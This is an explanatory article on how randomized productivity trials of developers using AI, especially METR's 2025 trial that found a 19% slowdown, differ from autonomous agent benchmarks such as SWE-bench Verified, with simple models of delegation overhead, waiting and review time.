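# Productivity trials of people using AI and tests of AI agents working alone: what each shows about capability

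## What do productivity trials and autonomous tests each measure?

Two kinds of study supply much of the evidence about how well AI systems do real work. In a productivity trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then compare how long they take, how much they produce or how good their work is. In an autonomous test, researchers give an AI agent a task, let it work without human help and score the result. An agent is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser, until it signals that the task is finished.

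In 2025 the two kinds of study seemed to contradict each other. According to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, the best agents could resolve between 40% and 52% of the issues (bug reports or feature requests) in SWE-bench Verified, then the standard coding test. But *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI than on tasks where it was not allowed.

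The coding test and the trial measured different quantities, so both numbers could be right. It is also possible that one of them is wrong, or that the test overstated the ability of agents that had practised on similar problems but could not cope with a real project.

### What a trial estimates

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI on working time as

S = E[time with AI allowed] / E[time with AI disallowed] − 1

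where E stands for the expected, or average, value. If S is −50%, tasks take half as long when people may use AI. If S is 0, AI makes no difference, and if S is +100%, tasks take twice as long. A negative value therefore means faster work. The 2025 result was S = +19%, so a task that would average 100 minutes without AI would average 119 minutes with it.

Researchers often speak of uplift, meaning the improvement in a person's work that access to AI causes, in time, output or value, but they use the term loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which tries to set standards for such trials, notes that the word implies a gain, although a treatment's effect can also be zero or negative, and that OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next.

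The coin flip matters because developers choosing for themselves might use AI for routine jobs and do the awkward ones by hand, and a simple comparison of times would then overstate how much time AI saves. Random assignment makes the two groups of tasks equally hard on average, so a difference in time larger than chance would produce must come from the permission to use AI. Randomizing cannot remove a selection effect, the bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a follow-up METR trial, which more and more developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI.

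In the 2025 trial, "AI allowed" meant that developers could use any tool they liked, or none. S therefore measures the effect of having access to AI, with each developer deciding when to use it. The trial held the standard of the work roughly constant and let the time vary. Developers worked on an issue until they were satisfied, submitted it for review by a colleague and made the changes the reviewer wanted, and the time after review counted too. When the AI produced bad code, the damage therefore appeared in S as extra minutes, not as a failed task.

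Researchers must also choose whether to count active time or elapsed time. Active time is the time a person spends working on a task, while elapsed time runs from start to finish and includes waiting. If someone starts an agent and leaves for an hour's lunch, that adds an hour to the elapsed time and almost nothing to the active time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November of that year, counted active time. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model further on new data, and were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. METR reports this as a 1.8-fold speed-up, which is about −45% on the scale of S. This figure is not comparable to the +19% from 2025, because its baseline is work with an older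 AI rather than work without AI.

S depends on at least three things, and the agent's ability is only part of one of them. The first is how fast the person works without the agent. Suppose an agent always does a certain job correctly, and anyone who uses it spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 20 minutes checking the result. These 30 minutes are delegation overhead, the human time that goes into instructing an agent and checking or repairing its work. A newcomer who would have needed an hour by hand now needs 30 minutes, so S is −50%. A veteran who would have needed 20 minutes also needs 30, so S is +50%, because the overhead exceeds the time the job would have taken by hand. The agent's work is the same in both cases.

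The tool matters too, because people spend less time waiting for a faster one and less time fixing the output of a more reliable one. So does the way the person and the tool work together. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, cites specialists who run uplift studies in chemistry and biology as saying that results depend significantly on how proficient participants are with AI tools, and that participants often use the AI less than researchers expected. A change in any of these can change S even if the underlying model stays the same. This is why *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats a single trial as evidence about one configuration of people, tasks and tools, and not about AI in general.

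### What an autonomous test estimates

An autonomous test estimates p, the probability that the agent alone produces work that passes a stated check. SWE-bench Verified is a simple example, made up of 500 issues that people had already resolved in open-source Python projects (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). The agent receives the text of an issue and a copy of the code from before the fix, then edits the files without seeing the tests that will decide its score. An automated grader, a program that marks the work as pass or fail, then runs two sets of tests, and the agent must pass all of them. The first set failed before the human fix and passed afterwards, so it checks whether the problem is gone. The second set passed both before and after the fix and checks whether the agent has broken something else.

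An agent that passes 250 of the 500 issues has an estimated p of 0.5, where p is the chance of success on an issue drawn at random from this set. On a particular issue, the agent may succeed nearly always or never. The calculation includes neither people's time nor partial credit, so an attempt that needs one more line of code counts the same as a worthless one.

Competence here means this probability of acceptable work under stated conditions, and it depends heavily on those conditions. Changing the set of tasks changes p. GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original SWE-bench but 33.2% of the Verified version, from which reviewers had removed vague descriptions and unfair tests. Elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and retries that testers use to get a model's best performance, also changes p. OpenAI notes that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7%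 to 28.3% depending on the software around the model.

The check can matter even more. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet that worked alone on 18 issues from two of the projects in the 2025 trial. About 38% of its attempts passed the human developers' tests. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found none that a project could have adopted without changes. For roughly the same work, p was 0.38 by one check and close to zero by the other, so a value of p is incomplete without the check used to measure it. With a sample this small, neither figure is precise.

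Some evaluators convert such scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes with a stated probability, such as 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Time horizons make different test sets easier to compare, but they still describe p.

The scores from 2025 are now out of date. By February 2026 the top result on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, and OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, because many of the remaining problems had faulty tests and the leading models had seen some of the solutions in training. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to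 measure. Results still depend on how the work is checked, though. That same month, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its own capabilities index.

### Any value of one can go with any value of the other

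Only S includes a person's time, so you can infer little about either S or p from the other. Ordinary office and household jobs show this.

Suppose someone who rarely uses spreadsheets wants sales totals by region. The agent almost always gets this right, a few spot checks will confirm the result, and without the agent the person would spend an hour with the help pages. Here p is high and the work goes faster. Checking published research by rerunning its code may be a real case of this kind. After agents had nearly mastered CORE-Bench, a benchmark for that task, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reported a randomized study in which people working with agents finished sooner than people working by hand. The study had only five participants, all authors of the paper, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

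An equally dependable agent would slow down a bookkeeper who enters the same supplier's invoice every month in two minutes. Explaining the job and comparing every figure with the original would take four minutes, so S is +100% even though the agent makes no mistakes and p is close to 1.

AI can also speed up work when p is low. Suppose a man asks for a draft of a speech for his sister's wedding, and every draft has jokes that could be about anybody. If the check is "usable as it stands", p is nearly zero. But he can rewrite a draft in half an hour, and starting from a blank page would have taken him an hour. Early trials with programmers may be another example. Becker and colleagues cite two, from 2023 and 2024, in which AI cut the time for coding exercises by 56% and 21%. In August 2024, the best agents still resolved only 20% of the issues in the original SWE-bench. The comparison is loose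 because the exercises were artificial and simpler than most real issues.

The same man then asks the agent for a seating plan. Here p is low, because the agent does not know which cousins have stopped speaking to each other. He loses an evening correcting one plan after another before he gives up and does it himself with slips of paper.

The 2025 puzzle looks most like the bookkeeper's case, with an element of the wedding speech, because the agents could often produce working code, but the people using them were already very quick at the job and had to bring that code up to a demanding standard. Comparing the usual pair of studies can't show how much each of these factors contributed, because the trial and the test involve different tasks and different ways of using the model. An experiment can avoid this problem by including a combined arm, in which people and AI work together, and comparing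 it with people alone and AI alone on the same tasks.

### Three claims that people often merge

The claim that an agent can do a task is about p, and the claim that it helps a person do the task is about S. People often also assume, without saying so, that the agent's makers trained it under realistic conditions, which is a claim about the agent's history.

AI companies now train agents largely by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make the successful strategies more likely. The agent's training environment consists of the simulated tasks, tools and scoring rules it practises with. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe one environment that is a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests, much as in SWE-bench Verified.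 Others imitate Airbnb, Excel or a Bloomberg terminal, and the agent must find the cheapest two-bedroom flat or build a summary table.

Such imitations leave things out. A survey of the field, *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), observes that many of them simplify the problems they stand for, so that an agent which does well in them may struggle with the real ones. The realism gap consists of the differences between training environments and real use that make an agent perform worse in real use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, borrow a measure of its size from robotics:

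G = (score in the simulated environment) − (score in the real environment)

The agent and the measure must be the same in both terms. Liu and colleagues trace the difference to four sources: what the agent observes, what actions it can take, how its surroundings respond, and what counts as success. To illustrate a difference in what the agent observes, they cite tests in which users gave instructions in Chinese to software that expected English values. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool but entered the values in Chinese, and GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5%.

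The 2025 slowdown does not by itself establish a realism gap, though a gap is a reasonable hypothesis. Grading work by running tests takes few resources, so agents get a lot of practice at passing tests, and METR suggested at the time that this could make them better at work a program can mark than at work it cannot. But in the example of the veteran with the 20-minute job, the agent never failed in real use, so G could be zero, and S was still +50%. A large realism gap does not imply a slowdown either. An agent that had practised only in crude imitations of real work, and did much worse outside them, could still save a newcomer half an hour.

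## What happened when experienced developers were randomly allowed or denied AI tools?

METR found the 19% slowdown in a trial of 16 programmers working on software they knew very well. It recruited them from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each regularly contributed to one project's repository, which stores the shared code and a record of every change. On average, they had worked on that repository for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The average repository was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. The repositories included scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, and GHC, a compiler for the programming language Haskell.

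Earlier research had tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers most, and Becker and colleagues wanted to know how it affected experts. Between February and June 2025, the developers completed 246 tasks from their own projects, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in chat assistant and agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. These Anthropic models were then among the best available for coding.

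### From a to-do list to a measured time

Each developer listed issues that they wanted to fix anyway, splitting large ones into pieces that would take two hours or less. For each issue, they forecast how long it would take with AI and how long without. METR then flipped a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on that issue.

One issue involved a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it counted each exclamation mark as a separate sentence. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The issue was randomly assigned to "AI disallowed", and the fix took 24 minutes.

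When AI was off limits for an issue, developers could still use ordinary search engines, but not chatbots, agents or AI-based autocomplete. They could work through their lists in any order. They submitted each fix as a pull request, a proposed change that another contributor usually reviews before it becomes part of the project, and reported how many minutes they had worked before and after the review. The instructions asked for active time only, so time spent waiting for a reviewer did not count. Most developers also recorded their screens, which gave METR a way to check.

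If developers had picked their tasks after the coin flip, they might have saved the hard ones for when they could use AI, which would have made AI look slow. Fixing the tasks first also protects the measurement from padding. An AI tool may produce 200 lines of code where 100 would do, or make it easy to split one repair into three. That increases the number of lines or repairs without bringing the original issue closer to completion.

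The protection isn't perfect, because a task such as "improve the error messages" can grow while someone is working on it. Developers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time when they could use AI, although a difference of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.16). But the developers who noticed their tasks growing slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if growing tasks explained the slowdown.

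Random assignment determined only whether a developer was allowed to use AI on a task. Comparing tasks by actual use would have brought back the bias that randomizing removes. In the recordings that METR checked, developers did not use AI on about one in six of the tasks where it was allowed, and they used it on 3 of 54 tasks where it was not. Both kinds of exception make the two groups of tasks more alike, so the effect of using AI was probably somewhat larger than the effect of being allowed to use it.

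This design makes a slowdown rather puzzling. Developers who were free to ignore the AI should have been no slower than developers without it, unless they didn't notice it was slowing them down, or noticed and didn't mind.

### The result and the size of the correction

Dividing the average time with AI allowed by the average time without it gives a slowdown of 34%, well above the published 19%, because the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. Before the tasks were assigned, developers forecast how long each would take without AI. Their forecasts averaged 116 minutes for the tasks that ended up in the AI group and 106 minutes for the others. A gap of that size is ordinary when 246 tasks are assigned at random, but it makes AI look worse than it was.

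Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression, a formula fitted to all the tasks at once:

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. α is a constant, δ measures how actual times rise with forecast times, and ε covers everything else that affects how long a task takes. β is the difference in log time between tasks with and without AI allowed, for tasks with the same forecast. Because the formula uses logarithms, the percentage effect is S = e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives the published 19% increase in time.

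You can reproduce most of the correction by hand. The tasks in the AI group looked about 9% harder (116 ÷ 106 ≈ 1.09). Dividing 1.34 by 1.09 gives about 1.23, so allowing for difficulty alone cuts the slowdown from 34% to roughly 23%. The logarithms also reduce the influence of a few very long tasks. The correction is fair to both groups because developers made their forecasts before the coin flip, so its result could not have influenced them. The forecasts were also informative about difficulty, since they had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times.

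METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as +2% to +39%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of an experiment. The data are therefore compatible with anything from almost no effect to a slowdown twice the headline figure, but are hard to reconcile with a sizeable time saving.

### Forecasts and afterthoughts

The developers' forecasts implied that AI would cut their time by 24%. METR also described the trial and the repositories to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists, and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

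In an exit survey after the work was over, the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%. The trial found that AI had increased their time, and their estimate was off by about 40 percentage points. Each developer gave a single overall figure rather than an estimate for each task, so this measure is cruder than the forecasts.

METR (2025) considered this error a more robust finding than the slowdown itself. The interval's lower end, +2%, is close enough to zero that a slightly different sample might have shown no slowdown, but it is still 22 points away from what the developers believed afterwards. METR considered titling its main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup", but put the slowdown in the title because it trusted the measurement and thought a chart about beliefs alone would have understated the slowdown.

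AI did not slow developers down on issues where they had expected it to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew as their expectations fell. They had some sense of where AI would be more useful, but they overestimated its benefit throughout. This would explain why they kept using a tool that slowed them down when they were free to ignore it, since people who believe AI is saving them a fifth of their day have no reason to stop. They may also have kept using AI because it made the work feel easier. Some developers said that working with it took less effort, though others noticed no difference, and 69% went on using Cursor after the trial.

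### How well the number holds up

The most obvious objection is that the trial had only 16 developers. The standard interval treats the 246 tasks as the source of chance variation, but tasks done by the same person resemble one another, so they provide less independent information than 246 unrelated tasks would. Becker and colleagues recalculated the interval with methods that group the tasks by developer and got similar answers. Repeatedly drawing new samples of developers and then of their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval, and an interval that begins at +2% doesn't have to widen much to include zero. Three quarters of the developers were slower with AI, so the average doesn't depend on one or two unlucky people. Even so, no calculation can establish that maintainers of other projects would have had the same result.

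A second worry is that developers timed themselves, and someone who enjoys using AI may lose track of time or count it differently. On the tasks with usable recordings, Becker and colleagues replaced the reported times with the length of the recordings and found a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks. Review of 27 issues was unfinished when the trial ended, so the researchers filled in the average time that developers spent on changes after review, which was only 9 to 15 minutes. They also tested much more extreme assumptions, with a full hour for each unreviewed task in one group and no time for those in the other. The estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23%.

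The lack of blinding is harder to deal with, because developers know whether they are using AI. Several said that being in a study had led them to use AI more than was sensible. Those who reported experimenting with AI, or using it as much as possible, had a larger slowdown than those who used it as normal, although the groups were too small for a firm conclusion. Developers could also choose the order of their work. If they did the tasks without AI first and left the others until they were tired, their fatigue would make AI look slower than it was. Nobody reported doing this, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

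METR paid developers $150 an hour, which a sceptic might also criticise because working slowly lost them no money. A bonus for each finished issue, however, would have encouraged them to split their work into smaller pieces or submit it before it was ready.

Unfinished work could also have biased the comparison. If developers gave up on hard tasks after learning they couldn't use AI, that group would be left with the easy ones. Developers left 13 assigned issues undone, split almost evenly between the groups, and deliberately dropped another 24, most often because they turned out to be too hard. Among developers who left no assigned issue undone, the slowdown was 21%. Among those who used comparable editors for both kinds of task, the slowdown was 24%, so an unfamiliar editor is not a good explanation either. Four other ways of calculating the effect also produced a slowdown.

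Errors in timing or arithmetic are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the trial had few participants, and they knew which tasks allowed AI. Only further trials could remove these weaknesses.

### Why earlier trials had found savings

Three earlier experiments had instead found that AI tools made programmers more productive, which explains much of the surprise. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reported that access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, cut the time for a set exercise by 56%. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) estimated a 21% time saving among engineers at Google. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) measured completed work instead of time and found that people who took up Copilot completed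 26% more.

| Trial | People | Work | AI tools | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers | One small exercise, the same for everyone | GitHub Copilot, 2022 | Elapsed time until all tests passed | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers | One larger exercise in unfamiliar code | Three internal Google tools, 2024 | Logged time in the editor and related tools | 21% less time |
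| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies | Their normal jobs | GitHub Copilot, 2022–23 | Pull requests completed per week | 26% more output |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers | 246 issues in their own projects | Mostly Cursor Pro with Claude, early 2025 | Self-reported active time, including changes after review | 19% more time |

Peng and colleagues hired programmers through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and asked them to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The programmers could see the 12 automatic tests their code had to pass, and their pay ranged from $20 to $160 depending on how fast they were. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average and those without it took 161. The Copilot group thus took 56% less time, with a wide confidence interval of 21% to 89%.

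A toy web server is a nearly ideal task for an AI model, because it requires no knowledge of an existing project and the model has probably seen many similar programs in training. The freelancers were also finished as soon as the tests passed, whereas METR's developers had to satisfy themselves and then a reviewer. METR's developers overestimated how much AI helped them, but the freelancers underestimated it, guessing that Copilot had made them 35% more productive. People's estimates of their own uplift are therefore unreliable, but not always too high.

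The exercise at Google was more like real work. Engineers started from ten unfamiliar files containing 474 lines of code and had to build a service that recorded an imaginary product's messages in Google's storage system. They took 96 minutes on average with AI and 114 without, a saving of 16%. The better-known figure of 21% comes from a regression that also adjusts for the engineers' seniority, the hours they spend coding each day and how often they use AI. On the scale of S, its interval runs from about −40% to +3%. The evidence for a saving at Google was therefore no stronger than the evidence for a slowdown in METR's trial, and arguably a little weaker, although people often cite the 21% as if it were settled.

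Cui and colleagues studied far more people, in their ordinary jobs at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed manufacturer. Their data were still noisy, because programmers' output varies a lot from week to week. The estimates for the three companies were 27%, 18% and 54%, and only Microsoft's was clearly different from zero. The combined figure has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 6% to 46%. Accenture had also abandoned an earlier experiment after large layoffs. Including that experiment's incomplete results, which point towards a loss, lowers the combined figure to 21%.

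If people worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, 26% more pull requests would mean about 21% less time on each. But the size may have changed. Developers weren't working on fixed tasks, so an AI that encouraged them to submit their work in smaller pieces would raise the count without raising productivity. Cui and colleagues reply that each company has settled habits about how much work goes into a pull request. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of the work after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture the share of code compilations that succeeded fell by 17%.

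The 26% and METR's 19% also measure different effects. Many developers ignored the offer of Copilot, and at Microsoft only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks. Cui and colleagues used the random invitations to estimate the 26%, which is the effect of adopting Copilot on developers who adopted it because they were invited. The effect of the invitation alone was much smaller, because it includes invited developers who never tried Copilot. METR's 19% is the effect of being allowed to use AI, and it includes tasks on which developers chose not to use it.

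Employees of Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub helped write both Copilot papers, and Paradis and colleagues acknowledge the risk in testing their own company's tools. METR had no product to sell, but the slowdown it found seemed to contradict its earlier research showing rapid progress in AI agents.

Of these four trials, only METR's combined recent models, real tasks, people who knew their code well and a measure of success fixed in advance. Because it differed from the others in so many ways, the comparison can't show which difference led AI to slow people down instead of saving them time. But it is evidence against weak AI being the main reason, since METR's developers had much better models than the freelancers of 2022 and still got a worse result.

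### Twenty possible causes

In the first version of their paper, Becker and colleagues considered 20 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown. They compared subgroups of tasks, watched recordings and interviewed the developers, then sorted the features by how well the evidence supported each as a cause.

Five explanations had support. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and so may have used it when it didn't help. They knew their repositories extremely well, so it was hard for AI to do better than they did. The repositories were large and complicated, and developers said that AI did worse in such repositories. The AI was unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than half of its suggestions. Finally, it lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer described a line of code that looked unnecessary but was needed for an odd case involving older versions,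 and said that such things were very hard to explain to the model.

Three of these five causes are limits on the AI's competence at this work: its unreliability, its trouble with large repositories and its ignorance of unwritten rules. The developers' familiarity with their code would have reduced the benefit of even a good assistant, and their optimism affected only how often they used the AI. The slowdown is therefore some evidence that agents were less competent in real projects than their test scores suggested, which is how Becker and colleagues interpret it. But part of the slowdown would have remained with a more competent agent.

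The evidence was mixed or missing for nine more factors. Four concern the experiment's setup: developers may have overused AI because they were in a study, the issues were smaller than their usual work, AI may have led them to do more on each issue, and they chose the order of their tasks. With AI, developers may also have accepted a slower pace for more comfort or submitted worse first drafts. The other three are below-average skill with the tools, time spent waiting for the AI, and poor elicitation, since ordinary use of Cursor involves far less computing than a model can benefit from.

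The evidence was against the other six: an unfamiliar editor, broken rules about AI use, abandoned issues, a faulty measure of time, a faulty formula and outdated models. A later version of the paper adds a 21st feature to the unclear group. Programmers who depend heavily on AI may have avoided a study that would forbid it half the time, and one participant said afterwards that this restriction would probably keep them from joining another.

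Becker and colleagues call this sorting of possible causes speculative. With 246 tasks, subgroups can easily differ by chance, and 20 comparisons between subgroups will probably produce several such differences. The sorting also doesn't show how much of the 19% slowdown is due to each factor, such as familiarity or unreliability.

### Claims the trial does not support

Newspaper readers could easily have taken the result to mean that AI does not help programmers. To prevent this, Becker and colleagues listed six claims for which their study provides no evidence:

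- AI fails to speed up many or most software developers.
- AI fails to speed up people in other kinds of work.
- Future AI will fail to speed up developers like these on projects like these.
- No better way of using the existing tools would have saved these developers time.
- Developers with much more experience of AI would have been slower too.
- AI slowed these developers down on every task.

The researchers also note that their findings are compatible with AI saving a lot of time for someone starting a small new project or working in unfamiliar code. Most programmers do at least some work of this kind, and few are leading contributors to a ten-year-old project with a million lines of code.

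The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus, so the 19% figure does not show how much time they would gain or lose with the agents of late 2026. By February 2026, METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, although a follow-up trial provided only very weak evidence of how much.

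## How much do prompting, waiting and review affect a trial's result?

A simple model shows how large the delegation overhead can get before it cancels the benefit of using an agent. Suppose a person needs h minutes to do a task alone. With an agent, they spend d minutes on prompting and review, and the agent's work is acceptable with probability p. If it isn't, they throw it away and do the task by hand. Their expected active time is

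T = d + (1 − p)h

The person pays d every time, but pays h only when the agent fails. T is less than h only if p > d/h. In other words, the agent's success rate has to exceed the overhead as a fraction of the time the task takes by hand. Dividing T by h and subtracting 1 gives the effect on working time, S, that a productivity trial estimates:

S = d/h − p

To get from an autonomous test's result to a trial's, you therefore need d/h, which neither kind of study usually reports.

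### One agent, two tasks

Suppose an agent has p = 0.4 and an overhead of 30 minutes. If a task takes two hours by hand, the expected time with the agent is 30 + 0.6 × 120 = 102 minutes, which is 15% shorter. If a task takes 40 minutes by hand, the expected time is 30 + 0.6 × 40 = 54 minutes, which is 35% longer, even though the agent is equally competent in both cases.

These figures are averages, and no single task takes the average time. On the two-hour task, the person finishes in 30 minutes four times out of ten and needs 150 minutes the other six times. Because the outcomes vary so much, the person would find it hard to judge from memory whether the agent was saving time overall.

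By the same formula, raising p from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers S by 10 percentage points on either task. Cutting the overhead by 10 minutes lowers S by about 8 points on the long task and 25 points on the short one. On short tasks, instructing and checking the agent faster can therefore help more than using a better agent.

Careful prompting involves the same trade-off. Spending an extra 10 minutes on the instructions saves time overall only if it raises the chance of success by more than 8 percentage points on the long task, or 25 on the short one, unless it also makes the review quicker. But some improvements take almost no time. During the 2025 trial, METR watched developers' recordings and occasionally emailed them tips, such as telling the agent explicitly which files were relevant.

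People also tend to try again after a failure. *Not So Fast* (Newman, 2025), an essay about the trial, describes developers prompting the AI, waiting, reviewing its code, discarding it and prompting again, often until they gave up and wrote the code themselves. Each new attempt takes d minutes and saves h minutes with probability p, so it is worthwhile under the same condition as the first. Allowing one retry reduces the expected time on the long task from 102 minutes to 91, but increases it on the short task from 54 to 62.

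This calculation assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If the agent failed because the prompt left out an unwritten rule of the project, and the new prompt leaves it out too, the second attempt might have only a 20% chance of success. A retry on the long task would then take 30 minutes and save 24 on average. One developer told Becker and colleagues about losing at least an hour to failed attempts with AI before undoing all its changes and solving the problem alone.

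### Waiting, and work done in parallel

So far the model has included only active time. Suppose the agent takes 60 minutes to run on the two-hour task, and the person does something else while it runs. Active time is still 102 minutes, but elapsed time is now 162 minutes, which is 35% longer than doing the task by hand. The agent still helps someone who has plenty of other work to do, but it delays someone who needs the result as soon as possible, such as a person whose website is down.

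Waiting counts as inactive time only if the person can use it for something else, so 20 seconds spent watching the screen does not count. The developers in the 2025 trial reported active time, but their instructions did not cover how to count the time when an AI tool was generating code. They probably counted most of these short waits as work. Longer waits are harder to classify. In METR's follow-up trial, some developers had difficulty reporting their time because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran.

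Working on several tasks at once can eliminate nearly all the waiting. Suppose someone has four of the two-hour tasks, and the 30 minutes of overhead on each consists of 10 for prompting and 20 for review. They spend 40 minutes starting four agents, wait 30 minutes for the first to finish, and then review and repair the work without waiting again. The total is 438 minutes, compared with 480 by hand and 648 if they did the tasks one at a time and waited for each agent.

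| Case | By hand | Active time with the agent | Elapsed time with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour task, no waiting | 120 min | 102 min | 102 min |
| 40-minute task, no waiting | 40 min | 54 min | 54 min |
| Two-hour task, 60 minutes of waiting | 120 min | 102 min | 162 min |
| Four two-hour tasks in parallel, 60 minutes of waiting each | 480 min | 408 min | 438 min |

The last row is optimistic because it includes no time for switching between tasks. A person who has to remember what each agent was doing will have a larger d.

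### Half-finished work and missed errors

In the model, failed work saves no time. Real attempts often contain something usable, as with the wedding speech that needed half an hour of rewriting. To allow for this, you can replace p with q, the average fraction of the by-hand time that the agent's output saves. The effect on time becomes S = d/h − q.

The model's estimate of 102 minutes for the two-hour task also depends on the person catching every failure. If they miss one failure in five, and each missed failure later takes 240 minutes to find and repair, the expected time rises to 116 minutes, which removes most of the saving. But a trial that stopped the clock when the person submitted the work would record only 88 minutes, because the person would not have redone the work in the cases they missed. Careless review would therefore make the agent seem to save more time than it did.

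The 2025 trial partly avoided this problem because it also counted work after review, which averaged 15 minutes on tasks where AI was allowed and 9 minutes on the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Becker and colleagues thought the submissions in the two groups looked similar in quality. Errors that the reviewer also missed would not appear in the trial's times.

### Where the developers' time went in 2025

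METR's recordings let us compare the model with real work. People with programming experience watched 128 recordings and labelled what the developer was doing, to within about 10 seconds. Becker and colleagues then excluded recordings that were badly broken, showed forbidden AI use or differed in length by more than 20% from the time the developer reported. This left 74 tasks, including 44 with AI allowed.

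On those 44 tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. Compared with developers working without AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They also had somewhat more idle time, when nothing was happening on the screen.

These percentages need converting into minutes, because the tasks took longer with AI. In the earlier example, a task averages 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. If the labelled recordings are typical, reviewing and cleaning took about 11 of the 119 minutes and waiting took about 5. Waiting could account for about a quarter of the 19 extra minutes, and reviewing and cleaning for a little over half.

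Together they come to between 15 and 16 minutes, which is less than the whole slowdown. Newman also notes that, after adjusting for the longer total, developers spent less time on research and writing code when they had AI, and about the same on testing. Prompting and the extra idle time must have used up those savings and added the remaining three or four minutes.

Waiting for the AI may have indirectly caused some of the idle time. Newman suggests that it made people lose their concentration, so a short wait could waste more time than the wait itself. One developer said that larger changes took the AI a couple of minutes, another never waited more than about 20 seconds, and a third spent the waits on Twitter.

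The estimates in minutes are rough, and probably too low for the tasks with the largest slowdowns. Newman reports that many of those tasks are missing from the labelled set. Labelling was slow, so METR prioritised short recordings. Developers also often didn't record small changes they made after review.

The 9% figure also excludes the second term of the model, the time spent redoing failed work. Under the labelling rules, tidying AI code counted as cleaning if the developer kept most of it, but discarding it and writing their own counted as ordinary coding. The time lost to the AI's failures is therefore spread across several categories and can't be measured from the review category alone.

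Review took as long as it did partly because these developers were strict. Three quarters said they read every line of AI code they used. All said they had to modify it, and 56% often had to make major changes. With lower standards, d would have been smaller and p higher, and the slowdown might have disappeared without any change in the model.

### Why the acceptance rate is not p

Developers accepted less than 44% of the code Cursor generated, according to its logs for the 13 developers whose subscriptions METR provided. Using 0.44 as the value of p gives an implausible result. With S = 0.19, the formula would require d/h to be 0.63, or 63 minutes of overhead on a task that takes 100 minutes by hand. Reviewing, cleaning and waiting took only about 15 of those minutes. Prompting and idling would have had to fill the other 48, about 40% of all the time developers spent on tasks with AI.

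A better explanation is that an accepted suggestion was rarely a finished task. It might be one function out of several, and the developer usually had to edit it. The version of the model with q can allow for this. If prompting and extra idle time took 10 minutes on the 100-minute task, d/h would be about 0.26 and q about 0.07, so the AI's output would have replaced only 6 or 7 minutes of the developer's work. The 10 minutes is a guess, and a larger overhead would imply a larger q. Still, the calculation shows how people can accept a good deal of an assistant's code and save very little time.

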